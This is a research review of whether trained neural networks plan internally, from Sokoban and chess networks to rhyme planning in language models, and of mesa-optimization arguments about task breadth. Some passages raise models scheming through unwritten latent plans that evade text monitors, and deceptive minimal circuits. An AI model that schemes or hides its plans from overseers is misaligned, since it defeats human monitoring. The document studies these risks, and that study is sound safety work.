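# How narrow must a task be before trained models stop planning internally?

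## What is internal planning, and how is it detected?

In artificial intelligence research, internal planning means that a neural network represents future steps or outcomes and uses them to choose its present output. Two tic-tac-toe programs illustrate the difference between planning and following rules. The first follows a fixed list of rules: complete a line of three if possible, block the opponent's line if there is one, otherwise take the centre, then a corner. The second tries each move on a copy of the board, works through every possible sequence of replies, and picks the move with the best guaranteed result. The second program never loses, and neither does the first if it has a few extra rules about double threats, so someone who sees only the moves may not be able to tell which program is playing.

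Programmers wrote both programs, so anyone can read the code to see how they work. A neural network has no such code. Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the outputs are right, and researchers then have to work out how the network produces them. Some trained networks work through future steps, while others use rules of thumb. Researchers have not settled how narrow a task must be before the planning disappears, and the question matters in practice. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, warn that a language model that plans without writing its plan down could scheme without alerting the people who monitor its text. Papers on language models usually call this unwritten planning "latent planning".

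### Networks and how they learn

A neural network takes in an input, such as a board position or a stretch of text, as a list of numbers. Each layer multiplies and adds those numbers, using weights set by training, and passes the result to the next layer. The numbers in between are the network's activations, and one run from input to output is a forward pass. A language model produces one token (a word or a piece of a word) per forward pass, adds it to the text and runs again. It can also write out reasoning before it answers, which researchers call a chain of thought. Internal planning happens in the activations, which are numbers, so people can't simply read it as they can a chain of thought.

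Much of the evidence comes from reinforcement learning, in which a network acts, receives rewards, and has its weights adjusted to make rewarded actions more likely. Model-based methods give the network an explicit world model, which is information that can be used to predict what state follows each action. The game-playing system MuZero, for example, learns a world model and searches it using a procedure its designers wrote. Model-free methods supply neither the world model nor the search. They can rely on stored estimates of how good an action tends to be, which *Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) calls cached values. If a model-free network plans anyway, it must have learned to do so during training.

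### From heuristics to search

A heuristic is a learned rule that maps features of the input to an output without working out the consequences. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur et al., 2024) gives the example of a network that plays a knight fork, an attack on two pieces at once, based only on where the pieces currently are. This rule often works because forks are often good moves.

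Look-ahead further requires that a specific future move or state affect the present choice. A player who gives up a knight because the rook will deliver checkmate two moves later is looking ahead, even if the player considered no other line. Search involves generating several candidate courses of action, evaluating them and choosing among them. Jenner and colleagues claimed only look-ahead for their chess network and left open whether it searches. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, later reported evidence that the same family of networks considers more than one line.

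Internal planning, as defined above, requires at least look-ahead and also includes search. Some researchers use a stricter definition. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) say a network plans only if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. Classical AI and neuroscience researchers define planning similarly. Reinforcement learning researchers have traditionally also required an explicit world model, but Bush and colleagues drop this requirement because it would rule out model-free planning by definition.

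The steps are less distinct than the definitions suggest. Sion points to successor representations, which store predictions of the states that tend to follow from the present one. A network that stores these predictions can choose flexibly and take the future into account without simulating any paths when it chooses.

"Goal-directed" is a separate label, for systems in which some target determines which outcomes count as good. NicholasKees and janus (2022), in *Searching for Search*, suggest checking whether the target is an input. In a route planner it is, because the same machinery finds a new route when the user enters a new destination. In a network that has only ever served one goal, the target may be spread through all the rules, with no separate part that could be replaced. Goal-directed behaviour does not imply planning, since a thermostat is goal-directed in a thin sense and represents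 no future at all. Representing future outcomes also does not establish goals, beliefs and desires in the fuller sense, as Sion notes. Safety researchers worry most about the combination of planning and goal-directedness, which they call a mesa-optimizer, meaning a trained model that itself runs an optimization process towards some objective.

### Four ways for a task to be narrow

People call a task narrow for at least four reasons. It may present so few distinct situations that a network could in principle store an answer for each. It may have a short horizon, meaning that the right output depends only on consequences a few steps ahead. It may involve few goals. Or it may have a small output, such as yes or no. Below, task breadth means the number of different situations and goals a model is trained to handle, not the horizon or output size.

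These properties come apart in ordinary examples.

| Task | Distinct situations | Horizon | Goals | Possible outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | fewer than 20,000 boards | nine moves at most | one | nine squares |
| Sokoban on an 8×8 grid | far too many to list | up to about 120 steps | one | five actions |
| Directions within one village | a few hundred street corners | a dozen turns | any address | left, right, straight on |
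| Choosing "a" or "an" before a noun | as many as there are nouns | a word or two | one | two words |

The Sokoban row is instructive because the task is very narrow in output size and number of goals, but not at all narrow in situations and horizon. Sokoban is a puzzle in which a figure pushes boxes onto marked squares, and a careless push can leave a box stuck for good. The network that Bush and colleagues studied has only five possible outputs (four directions and standing still). Yet Sokoban is PSPACE-complete, which means that its general form is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory.

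Similarly, a choice as small as "a" or "an" can depend on a word that a language model has not yet written. When the model continues "Someone who handles financial records is", the right next word is "an" because the word after it should be "accountant".

### Failing a task also looks like not planning

A task is below the threshold only if the model does it well without planning. Hanna and Ameisen gave language models sentences such as "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", which should continue with "is 1". The small models produced the correct number but put the wrong verb before it, writing that there "are 1 dog". They did not plan the verb around the number, but because they got the verb wrong, this does not show that the task needs no planning.

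In *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, Nagar and Tan (2026) trained three small language models to play tic-tac-toe by reinforcement learning on the game's legal positions, with the best moves computed exhaustively in advance. They split the models' activations into separately interpretable features, which clearly represented whose turn it was and how far the game had gone but barely represented double threats or the board's symmetries. This suggests that the models played by rules of thumb. Depending on the model and the setup, they found a best move 27% to 76% of the time. On positions with five or more legal moves, the strongest model scored 63.6%, where random legal moves would score 39.2%. Rules of thumb therefore seem to have improved play, but whether they are enough for a language model to play soundly remains open.

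Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 chess puzzles and kept only the 22,500 or so that the network they were studying solved and a weaker network did not. If the network misses the winning line, there is no reason to expect that line in its activations, and any other line it may have followed would be very hard to find.

### Behaviour and probes

Behaviour is the weakest kind of evidence for internal planning. In Sion's example, a left turn at a junction may follow from weighing two paths, from a cached response or from a local rule. Cleverer behavioural tests help somewhat. Bush and colleagues forced their Sokoban network to stand still for up to five steps at the start of a level, and it then solved more of the difficult levels. This fits planning, since a planner would use the time to improve its plan, but it does not show what happened during the pause. A bad move also does not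 prove that a network failed to look ahead. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) describes a chess network in which learned preferences override look-ahead.

A probe is a small classifier trained to read one piece of information from a network's activations, such as the move a chess network will make two turns later. The probe might compute the answer itself instead of reading it from the network, so good studies check for this. Jenner and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on a copy of their network with random weights. It got 15% right, compared with 92% on the trained network. Bush and colleagues compared their probes with ones given only the raw board.

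Even a perfectly accurate, well-controlled probe can suggest planning where there is none. Hanna and Ameisen give the example of a model that always prints 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. Suppose it has just printed 4. Its activations hold the number 4, because it needs that number to add 2. A probe trained to predict the number three steps ahead learns to add 6, so it always correctly answers 10. The model has computed only the next number, 6, and the probe did the rest of the arithmetic.

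Sion ran into a subtler version of this problem while probing a language model for paths it did not choose. In one design, a decoder that could tell which option the model had picked could identify the unchosen one by elimination. Sion then built matched pairs of worlds that removed this shortcut, and accuracy was 52.1%, compared with 50% for guessing. Sion drew no conclusion about whether the model had represented the unchosen path. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) did find that models hold more information about correct branches they did not take than about unrelated decoys. This is a step from look-ahead towards search, but it is still only evidence about what the activations contain.

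Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, distinguish information that is present in a network from information that the network uses. In a rhyming poem, activations at a line break may contain information about the coming rhyme only because they encode the last word of the previous line, and later computation may never use that information. Ma and Rui therefore separate "planning-compatible representations", which a probe can find, from "causally active planning sites", which require an intervention to establish. They found models that had planning-compatible representations but no causally active planning sites.

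Nagar and Tan's tic-tac-toe models show the same gap. Probes at every layer separated legal boards from impossible ones without error, but the models still proposed ordinary moves on the impossible boards. Hanna and Ameisen tested for this gap with short stories. In some models, a probe could often predict from the prompt alone which animal the next sentence would introduce. When they copied in the activations from a prompt that had led to a different animal, the story switched to that animal less than 10% of the time.

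### Intervening on the network

That last experiment used activation patching, which copies activations from one run into another to see whether the output changes. Ablation, a cruder method, removes or zeroes part of the network. Both test whether the network uses a piece of information, which probes cannot do.

A good patching experiment depends on the choice of the second run. Jenner and colleagues took a chess puzzle and made a "corrupted" version by changing a single detail, such as adding or removing a piece. They kept only changes that strongly altered their network's preferred move but hardly affected a weaker network, reasoning that such changes would not affect shallow heuristics. Then they copied activations from the corrupted run into the clean one, one square at a time. Where the network's preference for the winning move fell sharply, the overwritten activation had held information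 the network needed. Patching also needs controls, because any disturbance may change the output. Ma and Rui replaced activations with zeros, or with activations from a sentence about the weather, and neither produced the new rhyme that proper patching did.

Patching alone still lets the counting model through. Overwrite its 4 with a 5 and it will print 7, 9, 11, so the intervention has changed a number three places ahead. Nobody would say the model had been aiming at 10. Hanna and Ameisen therefore ask for two things before they speak of planning:

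- Forward planning: an internal representation of a future word or concept causes the model to produce it later, at least two tokens on.
- Backward planning: the same representation shapes the earlier words so that the planned one fits.

The counting model meets neither condition, because it never represents 10 in advance. A model that continues "The capital of Texas" with "is Austin" might meet the forward condition, because removing a representation of Austin at the word "Texas" may prevent "Austin" from appearing later. But "is" would have come next whatever the capital was called, so nothing suggests backward planning. In "an accountant", by contrast, the choice of article depends on the noun that follows.

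In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) turned a similar idea into a checklist. They look for a feature that promotes a particular future word, subtract it at an earlier position, and let the model continue writing. The feature passes only if the next token changes, at least one token between there and the future word changes, and the future word disappears. They gave Google's small model Gemma-2-2B the opening line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." No feature passed. The features for "habit" mattered only at the very last moment, so the model apparently rhymed without planning. This is the kind of case relevant to this report's question, though one couplet is thin evidence.

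Steering strengthens or weakens a chosen direction in a model's activations to change its behaviour. It is a sharper test than ablation because the researcher specifies the new behaviour in advance, and damage alone is unlikely to produce it. In the best-known example, Anthropic researchers studied how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets. Jacopin (2026) recounts in *Planning or Improvisation?* that they inserted the feature for a different rhyme word before the model wrote the line, and the line ended on that word in 70% of 25 poems. In the one poem where they varied the position of the insertion, it worked only at the line break.

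Steering results can also mislead. Nainani and colleagues keep a "can't say" category partly for cases where steering turns the output into nonsense, since ruining a sentence removes the planned word along with everything else. Jacopin objects that the best place to steer a network may simply be the place closest to its output. In small open models, steering worked best at the last token before the rhyme, but random features also had most of their much smaller influence there. When Jacopin steered one model at the line break, the inserted word became the first word of the new line in 703 of 720 samples, while the rhyme stayed the same.

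Bush and colleagues combine several of these methods. They first probe the network for concepts a plan would need, then check whether those concepts develop into connected routes as the network runs, and finally use the probe's directions to steer the network onto a route they choose. I would trust that sequence more than any single test.

A reconstructed circuit is stronger evidence still, because it shows which parts of the network carry the plan and how the weights build it. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) reconstructs such a circuit for a Sokoban network. The plans are stored in identifiable channels, so they can be read without a probe, and particular weights extend a path square by square until it reaches a target or an obstacle. Reconstructions for language models are partial. Hanna and Ameisen's feature circuits give exact influences between features, but only with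 the attention patterns held fixed. These patterns determine how much each earlier token contributes to the current one, and the circuits leave out any effect a feature has by changing them.

### Search that is hard to recognise

These methods are all better at finding planning than at ruling it out. In *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, Jacopin (2026) tried to redirect a small model's rhymes with six standard techniques. None worked, but steering sparse features had a strong effect. The first version of the paper interpreted this as evidence of a plan that the six techniques had missed. A correction in July 2026 noted that the effect came from right next to the output and that steering at the line break did nothing, so there may have been no such plan. Either way, the result depended on the technique, so the later paper describes a plan at the line break as "not recovered"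 rather than "refuted".

NicholasKees and janus give a more general reason for caution. Researchers tend to look for textbook search, which lists candidate solutions and scores them, but skilled people rarely work this way. Chess masters remember groups of pieces as single units, which shrinks the space they have to search, and they may look for threats before moves. Someone planning a long trip decides to fly before comparing itineraries. A network that searched over threats, or over its own compressed code, might contain no representation of a candidate move for a probe to find, and the code would look more like noise the more compressed it was.

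The post *Clarifying mesa-optimization* doubts that networks contain a clean search procedure to find. It compares a network to a chess grandmaster with one second to move, who probably relies on heuristics rather than searching a tree of variations. Years of slower calculation have shaped those heuristics, and they approximate its results. On this view, networks mix rules of thumb with fragments of search, and no sharp line separates those that plan from those that do not. Planning would then decline gradually as tasks narrow, rather than stop at a threshold. The post also predicts that networks trained on mazes, chess or small packing problems will not rediscover the textbook algorithms, but will use heuristics that share some aspects of them. A commenter disagreed about the packing problems, expecting a network with enough layers to learn the exact procedure.

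## Why would a broader task make a network plan?

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives the best-known account of what would determine a network's mix of search and rules of thumb. It argues that varied tasks favour search, and it coined the term mesa-optimizer. The paper counts a system as an optimizer only if it searches internally through possible outputs, policies or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside the system. This definition is narrower than internal planning because it excludes looking ahead along a single line.

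"Risks from Learned Optimization" makes a theoretical argument. It suggests that mesa-optimization is likely mainly in systems more advanced than those of 2019, and that it would be hard to tell whether any given network was doing it.

### Tuned rules or a search procedure

A policy is a rule that maps each situation to an action. Hubinger and colleagues measure in bits the work of finding a good policy. Each bit halves the set of remaining candidates, so picking one policy out of 1,024 takes ten bits. They hypothesise that any given level of performance requires a minimum number of bits.

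Training can supply those bits by adjusting the weights until the network holds finely tuned rules, or by building in a search procedure that does some of the selecting each time the network runs. The rules have to work in every situation the network may meet, while the search only has to find a good action for the current one. It can do this even if nothing similar came up in training.

Hubinger and colleagues use evolution as a rough analogy. Natural selection tuned plants' responses directly, and these responses have to be simple because they must work in many circumstances. Animals with nervous systems can work out a response to the situation they are in.

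Search isn't always worth the computation it takes, though. Developers often spend far more computation on training a network than on running it, so it is more efficient to do the computation during training than at runtime. Hubinger and colleagues therefore expected many networks of the time to contain only well-tuned heuristics. They gave tic-tac-toe as an example of a task that doesn't need search.

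### The formula

Suppose a task consists of N different situations, each of which needs a completely different policy. Training has P bits to spend in total, a quantity roughly proportional to the number of training steps. Let x be the number of bits that the network's own search contributes in each situation, and let f(x) be the number of bits that training must spend to build a search procedure that good. The remaining P − f(x) bits go into tuned rules, and the N situations have to share them. Each situation therefore receives (P − f(x))/N bits from training and x bits from search. Hubinger and colleagues assume that training settles on the value of x that makes the sum largest:

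x* = argmax over x of (P − f(x))/N + x

Here "argmax" means the value of x that maximizes the expression, and x* denotes that value. The value of f(x) cannot exceed P, and the network's computing power limits x.

As the number of situations, N, grows, each one's share of the tuned rules shrinks because N divides the first term. N doesn't divide the second term, so the search procedure still contributes its full x bits in every situation.

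Some invented numbers illustrate this. Suppose the only search procedure available provides 20 bits, enough to single out one course of action among about a million, and takes a fixed 10,000 bits to learn. Without search, each situation gets P/N bits of tuning. Learning search removes 10,000/N of those bits and adds 20, a net change of 20 − 10,000/N per situation. That is a loss of 80 bits at N = 100, zero at N = 500, and a gain of 10 bits at N = 1,000. The comparison doesn't depend on P, provided that training can supply the 10,000 bits.

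This example has a sharp threshold because the amount of training needed for search is fixed. If that amount instead rises smoothly, with each further bit of search needing more training than the last, the best x is where one more bit of search would take exactly N bits of training. Search would then grow gradually as the task broadened, with no particular N at which planning began. Hubinger and colleagues expect something closer to a sharp threshold, because training improves a network by small steps and a search algorithm may bring no benefit until a large part of it is in place. They add that training might therefore never find such an algorithm, even where it would work very well.

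### What the formula leaves out

Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with many questionable assumptions. One is that every situation needs its own policy. Tic-tac-toe has thousands of boards, well above the break-even point in the invented example, but the rule "complete a line of three if possible" covers many of them. N is much smaller than the number of boards because it counts only the separate answers the task requires once shared rules are taken into account. A task with endless situations can therefore still have a small N. One commenter on *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, the forum version of the argument, made a similar point about the language model GPT-2, which handled many tasks using a single policy of predicting text.

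The formula also ignores the point at which more bits stop improving play. Suppose P is a million bits and N is 1,000. Tuned rules supply 1,000 bits per situation, and search would raise this to 1,010. If 50 bits are enough to play perfectly, the extra ten make no difference and there is no reason to learn search. The formula therefore overstates the pressure towards search on small tasks with plenty of training, which are the tasks where one would hope to find a competent network that doesn't plan.

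Another commenter disputed the assumption that f(x), which measures how hard search is to learn, does not depend on the environment. The commenter argued that efficient search needs knowledge of the domain, and that some problems that are very hard in general become easy when they have a particular structure. The authors conceded that f(x) varies, but replied that environments differ mostly in how much search they need, and less in how hard search is to learn. If the commenter is right, a broader task makes a good search procedure harder to learn as well as more useful, and the break-even point moves up.

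It is also unclear how to measure any of this. A commenter asked how often gradient descent, the standard training method, halves the space of candidates. The best suggestion in the thread was to take the fraction of all possible weight settings that do at least as well as the trained network, and count how many halvings would produce a fraction that small. This definition is reasonable but very difficult to compute for a network of any size. The formula is more useful for predicting the direction of the effect, which experiments can check by varying the number of training tasks.

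### Why a single maze might be enough

Hubinger and colleagues also argue that training tends to favour simple solutions, an argument that does not depend on a large N. A network can save space by using the general structure of a task instead of storing an answer for each input, and a search procedure is one way to do that. Chess suits this kind of compression because heuristic-guided tree search, which follows the promising branches of possible play, works on every board. Random labels have no structure to exploit, so a network that has to learn them cannot save space this way.

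Even a network trained on only one maze could learn to solve all mazes, if training has a strong enough preference for short descriptions. If the maze has 1,000 junctions with two exits each, a list of turns takes 1,000 bits, while a general maze-solving program has a fixed length, however long the maze.

In this argument, the deciding factor is the length of the answer, which increases with the horizon, so reducing the number of situations may not be enough to remove planning. A task with one situation, one goal and a thousand steps could still favour a general solver.

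Limits on running time, by contrast, discourage planning. Search takes time, so a penalty on slow networks favours those that learn useful rules during training. Hubinger and colleagues conjectured that the smallest or shallowest circuit that solves a problem can never be a mesa-optimizer. Hubinger's later post, *Are minimal circuits deceptive?*, shows that if running machine learning is the fastest way to solve some natural tasks, and if that learning produces deceptive behaviour on one of them, then some natural task has a deceptive minimal circuit. Both conditions are substantial, but the result means that favouring speed does not by itself rule out a dangerous optimizer.

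Architecture also affects whether a network learns to search. A lookup table that learns each answer separately will never search, however broad the task. A recurrent network passes its activations from one time step to the next, so it can spread a long computation over several steps. Hubinger and colleagues therefore expected recurrence to make learned search more likely. Programmers can also reduce the need for learned search by writing a search procedure and leaving the network to supply only the objective.

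### Task restriction and the chess prediction

Hubinger and colleagues used the link between variety and search to propose what they call task restriction. Developers could train each AI system on a highly restricted set of tasks and build many separate services that together offer what one general system would. Hubinger and colleagues credit the idea to Eric Drexler and suggest only that it "might" work while staying competitive.

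The single maze shows one way the proposal could fail, and tasks that involve predicting people show another. A system that predicts human behaviour has to reason about beings who plan, and Hubinger and colleagues suggest that it could reuse the same machinery to plan for itself. A service that only drafts court judgments could be narrow by most measures and still need a detailed model of human deliberation. Commenters in the forum discussion were sceptical of the step from modelling planning to doing it. One noted that a system can reason about photosynthesis without being able to photosynthesise, though planning may be different because it is itself a kind of reasoning.

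In 2019 the strongest programs for chess, Go and shogi combined a neural network with a hand-written tree search. Hubinger and colleagues also predicted that a deep Q-network, a plain network trained by a model-free method, would plausibly have to learn something like tree search internally to play chess well. A footnote limits the claim to reasonable amounts of computation, because a network with unlimited memory could store the right move for every position.

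A commenter on the forum version disagreed, expecting that a sufficiently large and well-trained network could play well using only a very big bundle of heuristics. The commenter's evidence was that AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, seemed likely to remain very good even with its hand-written search switched off. The authors replied that AlphaZero without search plays at about International Master level, well below the full system, and they suspected that the network was already doing some search of its own. They also treated the question as one of degree, in which heuristics alone can achieve a lot but play improves as search is added. That is plausible, but it makes the prediction harder to refute, because "playing well" no longer has a fixed meaning. Jenner and colleagues' evidence of look-ahead in a chess network is relevant to the prediction but does not settle it, because a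 network can look ahead without doing tree search.

The same discussion included a game in which heuristics seem useless. Players take turns adding "A" or "B" to a string of text. After each turn, a scrambling function called SHA-256 replaces the string with an unpredictable-looking code. After ten turns, the first player wins if the code begins with a 1. No rule of thumb about good positions can help, because the scrambling leaves no pattern to use. The commenter who had defended heuristics accepted the example and restricted the claim to "realistic" tasks.

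The game also illustrates narrowness. If it always starts from an empty string, there are only 1,023 positions where a player must choose, and a network could memorise the best choice in each. The commenter who invented the game also proposed a one-player version that starts from a random string. The number of turns, the goal and the two possible outputs stay the same, but there are now far too many positions to memorise, which strengthens the case for search.

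### Does gradient descent select for search?

The compression argument has attracted the most sustained objection. Vendrov (2022), in *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, argues that it confuses two kinds of simplicity. Human programmers like short programs, and when computing time is unlimited, the shortest program is usually some form of search. Vendrov's extreme example is bogosort, which shuffles a list at random until it is in order. It is probably the shortest sorting program, but it is very slow.

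Gradient descent, by contrast, works on a network with a fixed number of layers, operations per layer and units of memory, and searches for the weights that make the best use of them. Any computation used to compare candidate actions is no longer available for a better direct rule. Vendrov also doubts that training favours short descriptions at all. Large networks are usually thought to generalise because training favours weights that are small in total magnitude, which is not the same as favouring a short program.

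Vendrov makes an exception for domains with few exploitable regularities, such as randomly generated mazes. Without shortcuts, direct rules perform badly and search is relatively efficient, so even a weak preference for simplicity could be enough to favor search. Vendrov also allows for networks that represent outcomes internally without comparing many candidates, so a network could still look ahead even if the argument is completely right.

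johnswentworth (2022), in *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It*, replied two days later that critics of learned search imagine an inefficient kind of search. Someone planning a trip to the grocery store doesn't generate complete trips and score them. They notice that time is the tightest constraint, find a gap in the calendar, and then choose whichever shop is nearby. In general, one can drop most of a problem's constraints, solve the easier version, and use its solution as a guide to the full one. In a maze, for instance, ignoring the walls gives the straight-line distance to the exit, which suggests where to explore first. This method for generating heuristics works on many problems, so a network could acquire it once and use it widely.

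The reply also explains why a network might learn a procedure that accepts any goal rather than only one. Search often breaks a problem into smaller ones. A driver going from Los Angeles to Seattle may first look for a route to Sacramento, which is the same kind of problem with a different destination. A procedure that accepts any destination can handle both, and takes less space than a separate procedure for each. Useful heuristics tend to depend on the environment and not on the goal, so many goals can share them. On this account, even a network with a single final goal might contain a search procedure that could work for other goals.

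In a comment on the reply, Vendrov conceded that the existence of general methods for generating heuristics was a strong reason to expect something like A*, a standard route-finding algorithm that explores the most promising paths first. He also thought the argument from subproblems had merit, but only for recurrent networks, and therefore not for transformers, the architecture behind most language models.

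Vendrov still rejected the compression argument. If training favoured short programs, it should be possible to shrink a model like GPT-3 by a factor of ten to a hundred, but performance collapsed after a factor of about two. Lucius Bushnaq, another commenter, answered that a factor of two is already a lot, and offered preliminary mathematics suggesting that pressure towards small weights may be similar to pressure towards short descriptions. Vendrov agreed that such a result would be decisive.

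Much of the remaining disagreement is about what "search" means. Vendrov considers a process more search-like the more candidates it evaluates, while johnswentworth
counts anything that takes a problem from a broad class and returns a plan that solves it. In *Does it need to be either "pure search" or "no search"?*, a comment thread on Vendrov's post, one participant was sure that AlphaZero's network performs search even without the hand-written part, and Vendrov expected that it doesn't. They soon agreed that they were probably using different definitions. A few months later, NicholasKees and janus concluded that researchers don't yet know what "search" is in the general sense that worries them.

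Both sides expect search, or something close to it, where situations are varied and shortcuts are scarce. They disagree about a network trained on a single long maze, and this matters for narrow tasks whichever definitions are used. If training strongly prefers short programs, the network may become a general solver, in which case restricting the task has not removed the search. If Vendrov is right, the network will probably just memorise the turns, which makes restricting the task look considerably more promising.

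### Many goals require a model of the world

None of these arguments proves anything about a particular network. There are theorems on a related question, whether a broad task forces a network to learn how its environment works. *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) studies networks biased towards low-degree functions, a mathematical form of simplicity. On a single task, this bias does not favour representing the hidden variables that generate the data, but training on several tasks can change that.

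In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove a stronger result about agents that pursue goals. Their environment has a finite number of states, and the agent chooses among at least two actions in each. The agent can always see which state it is in, and some sequence of actions leads from any state to any other. The probability that action a in state s leads to state s′ never changes, and a world model is an estimate of all these probabilities.

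The agent receives a goal as part of its input. The simplest goals are to reach some state immediately or eventually. Longer goals combine several of these in a fixed order, and the number of steps is the goal's depth, n. A goal can also include alternatives. Richens and colleagues describe a maintenance robot that must either repair a machine through a series of operations or find an engineer and report the fault.

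The agent may fall short of the best possible agent by up to a fraction δ, called its failure rate. If the best agent would achieve a goal with probability 0.8 and δ is 0.25, this agent must achieve it with probability at least 0.6. The requirement applies to every goal up to depth n.

Under these conditions, anyone who can observe which actions the agent chooses for different goals can calculate an estimate of each transition probability P. (This P has nothing to do with the P in the earlier formula.) For n greater than 1, the error is at most

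√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For a transition that happens half the time, P = 0.5, the bound works out as follows.

| Goal depth n | No failures (δ = 0) | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 2.24 |
| 11 | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.71 |
| 51 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.32 |
| 501 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.10 |

At depth 2 the bound is useless, because guessing 0.5 for every probability is never wrong by more than 0.5. At depth 51 a perfect agent reveals the probability to within 0.10. An agent only a tenth as reliable as the best one reveals just as much if it stays that reliable on goals of depth 501. So even an agent that usually fails needs accurate knowledge to be competent over long horizons.

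Rare events are an exception. If P is 0.01, the bound for a perfect agent at depth 51 is about 0.02, twice the probability, so the agent need not have learned whether such a transition can happen.

### How the proof works

The proof resembles a test of what a gambler knows about a biased coin. The gambler chooses between betting that ten tosses will give at most r heads and betting that they will give more than r. A gambler who knows the coin will take the likelier bet. Suppose the coin lands heads 30% of the time. The chance of at most two heads is 38%, so at r = 2 the gambler bets on more than two. The chance of at most three is 65%, so at r = 3 the gambler switches. The switch shows that the typical number of heads is three in ten tosses.

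Richens and colleagues replace the coin with a transition in the environment. The agent must go to state s, take action a, see whether s′ follows, and return to s, repeating this n times in all. It can meet the goal if s′ follows at most r times or if s′ follows more than r times, and its choice of action shows which outcome it is pursuing. As r increases, a good agent switches from pursuing "more than r" to pursuing "at most r" near the typical number of successes. An imperfect agent may switch a little early or late, which is why the error depends on δ. The proof needs only about n such goals, so the agent does not have to be good at everything.

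A further experiment tested the method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Agents with more training data could handle deeper goals, and the world model recovered from their choices became more accurate at the rate the theory predicts. This held even though every agent failed completely on some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions.

Their second theorem concerns agents with only immediate goals, where the desired state must follow directly from the first action. Even if such an agent always chooses the best action, its choices provide no useful information about the size of any transition probability. If one lever opens a door 90% of the time and another 60%, the agent only has to rank the first above the second, and it would make the same choice if the figures were 20% and 10%. An agent with a very short horizon therefore doesn't need a world model, however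 many states and goals the task includes, though it might learn one anyway.

The first theorem also does not apply to tasks with only one goal. Its proof relies on comparing the agent's choices under different goals, which is impossible if the agent's only goal is to win at chess. Chess may still require a lot of knowledge about what follows from each move, but this theorem does not prove that it does.

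### A world model is not a plan

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended the result in three ways. The original proof assumed an agent that always makes the same choice in the same circumstances, but Cifuentes allows random choices as long as δ is below one half. The limit is needed because the method relies on either-or questions. An agent that answered them by tossing a fair coin would achieve at least half the best possible success rate, yet its choices would reveal nothing.

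Another extension needs only goals with two alternatives, each a single sequence of steps. The original proof combined a huge number of sequences in one goal. For example, the agent chooses between getting s′ on the first try and missing it several times in a row. If P is 0.3, one success is less likely than three straight misses (34%) but more likely than four (24%). From the agent's choices in those two cases, we can infer that P is between about 0.28 and 0.32. With longer sequences, the error shrinks roughly in proportion to log n/n, which is faster than in the original theorem.

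The remaining extension covers environments that the agent cannot fully observe. The theorem holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, so that it never knows where it is. This is possible because the goals have no deadline, so an agent that wanders at random will eventually reach s, take action a and get some outcome, as often as the goal requires. The best policy in Cifuentes's proof makes only one intelligent decision, picking the likelier alternative at the start, and then wanders at random. Cifuentes notes that the result might fail if the agent had to achieve its goals quickly.

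An agent can thus satisfy the theorem while moving mostly at random, which hardly anyone would call planning. Richens and colleagues say they prove that a world model exists in the agent's policy, "not its specific use (e.g. for planning)". A lookup table shows the difference more clearly. Someone who knew all the probabilities could write a table listing the right choice for each of the proof's either-or goals. An observer could then recover the probabilities from the table, but an agent consulting it would not work out any consequences. The person who wrote the table would have done that beforehand, as training can for a network of tuned rules.

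The recovered model also comes from comparing the agent's responses to many different goals. Internal planning involves representing a future state during a single forward pass, and nothing in the proof requires a network to do that.

Newer theorems apply more directly to the agent's internal state. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) also uses bets, and shows that an agent that does well on average across a suitable range of prediction tasks must keep information in memory that distinguishes the relevant futures. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) notes that earlier results give the agent an explicit label for its task or environment. It studies agents that see only their own history, so anything they know about the world must be in memory. These results constrain what an agent must store, but the agent could still use a simple rule to act on a stored prediction instead of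 planning.

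## Does a network trained only on Sokoban plan?

Researchers have to examine a particular network's internals to find out whether it plans, because theorems about what an agent must know can't be used to determine this. The planning network they understand best plays only Sokoban.

### The game and the network

The levels in these studies have an eight-by-eight playing area with walls, four boxes and four targets. The player moves one square at a time, and walking into a box pushes it one square if the square beyond it is free. The player can't pull boxes, so a box in a corner stays there and a box against an outer wall can only slide along it.

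Some pushes look like progress but make the level impossible. For example, a target might lie at the entrance to a dead-end corridor with a box right next to it, while another box and target lie at the far end. Pushing the near box onto the near target earns a reward but seals the corridor.

In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019), Guez, Mirza and colleagues used model-free reinforcement learning to train a network with no built-in search on 900,000 levels. It received 10 points for finishing a level, 1 for each box it pushed onto a target and −1 for each box it pushed off one, with a small penalty for every step.

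The network has three layers and about 1.3 million weights, which is tiny by current standards. Each layer holds 32 grids of numbers, called channels, with the same shape as the board. A layer updates each square by combining the numbers in the three-by-three patch around it, using a small set of weights, called a kernel, that is the same for every square. The network runs its three layers three times before each move, then outputs a single action and keeps its activations for the next move.

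After a billion steps of training, the network solved 99% of new levels. Guez and colleagues also tested networks with a structure designed for planning. One that simulates possible futures using a learned model solved 84%, and one that imitates a standard planning algorithm solved 56%.

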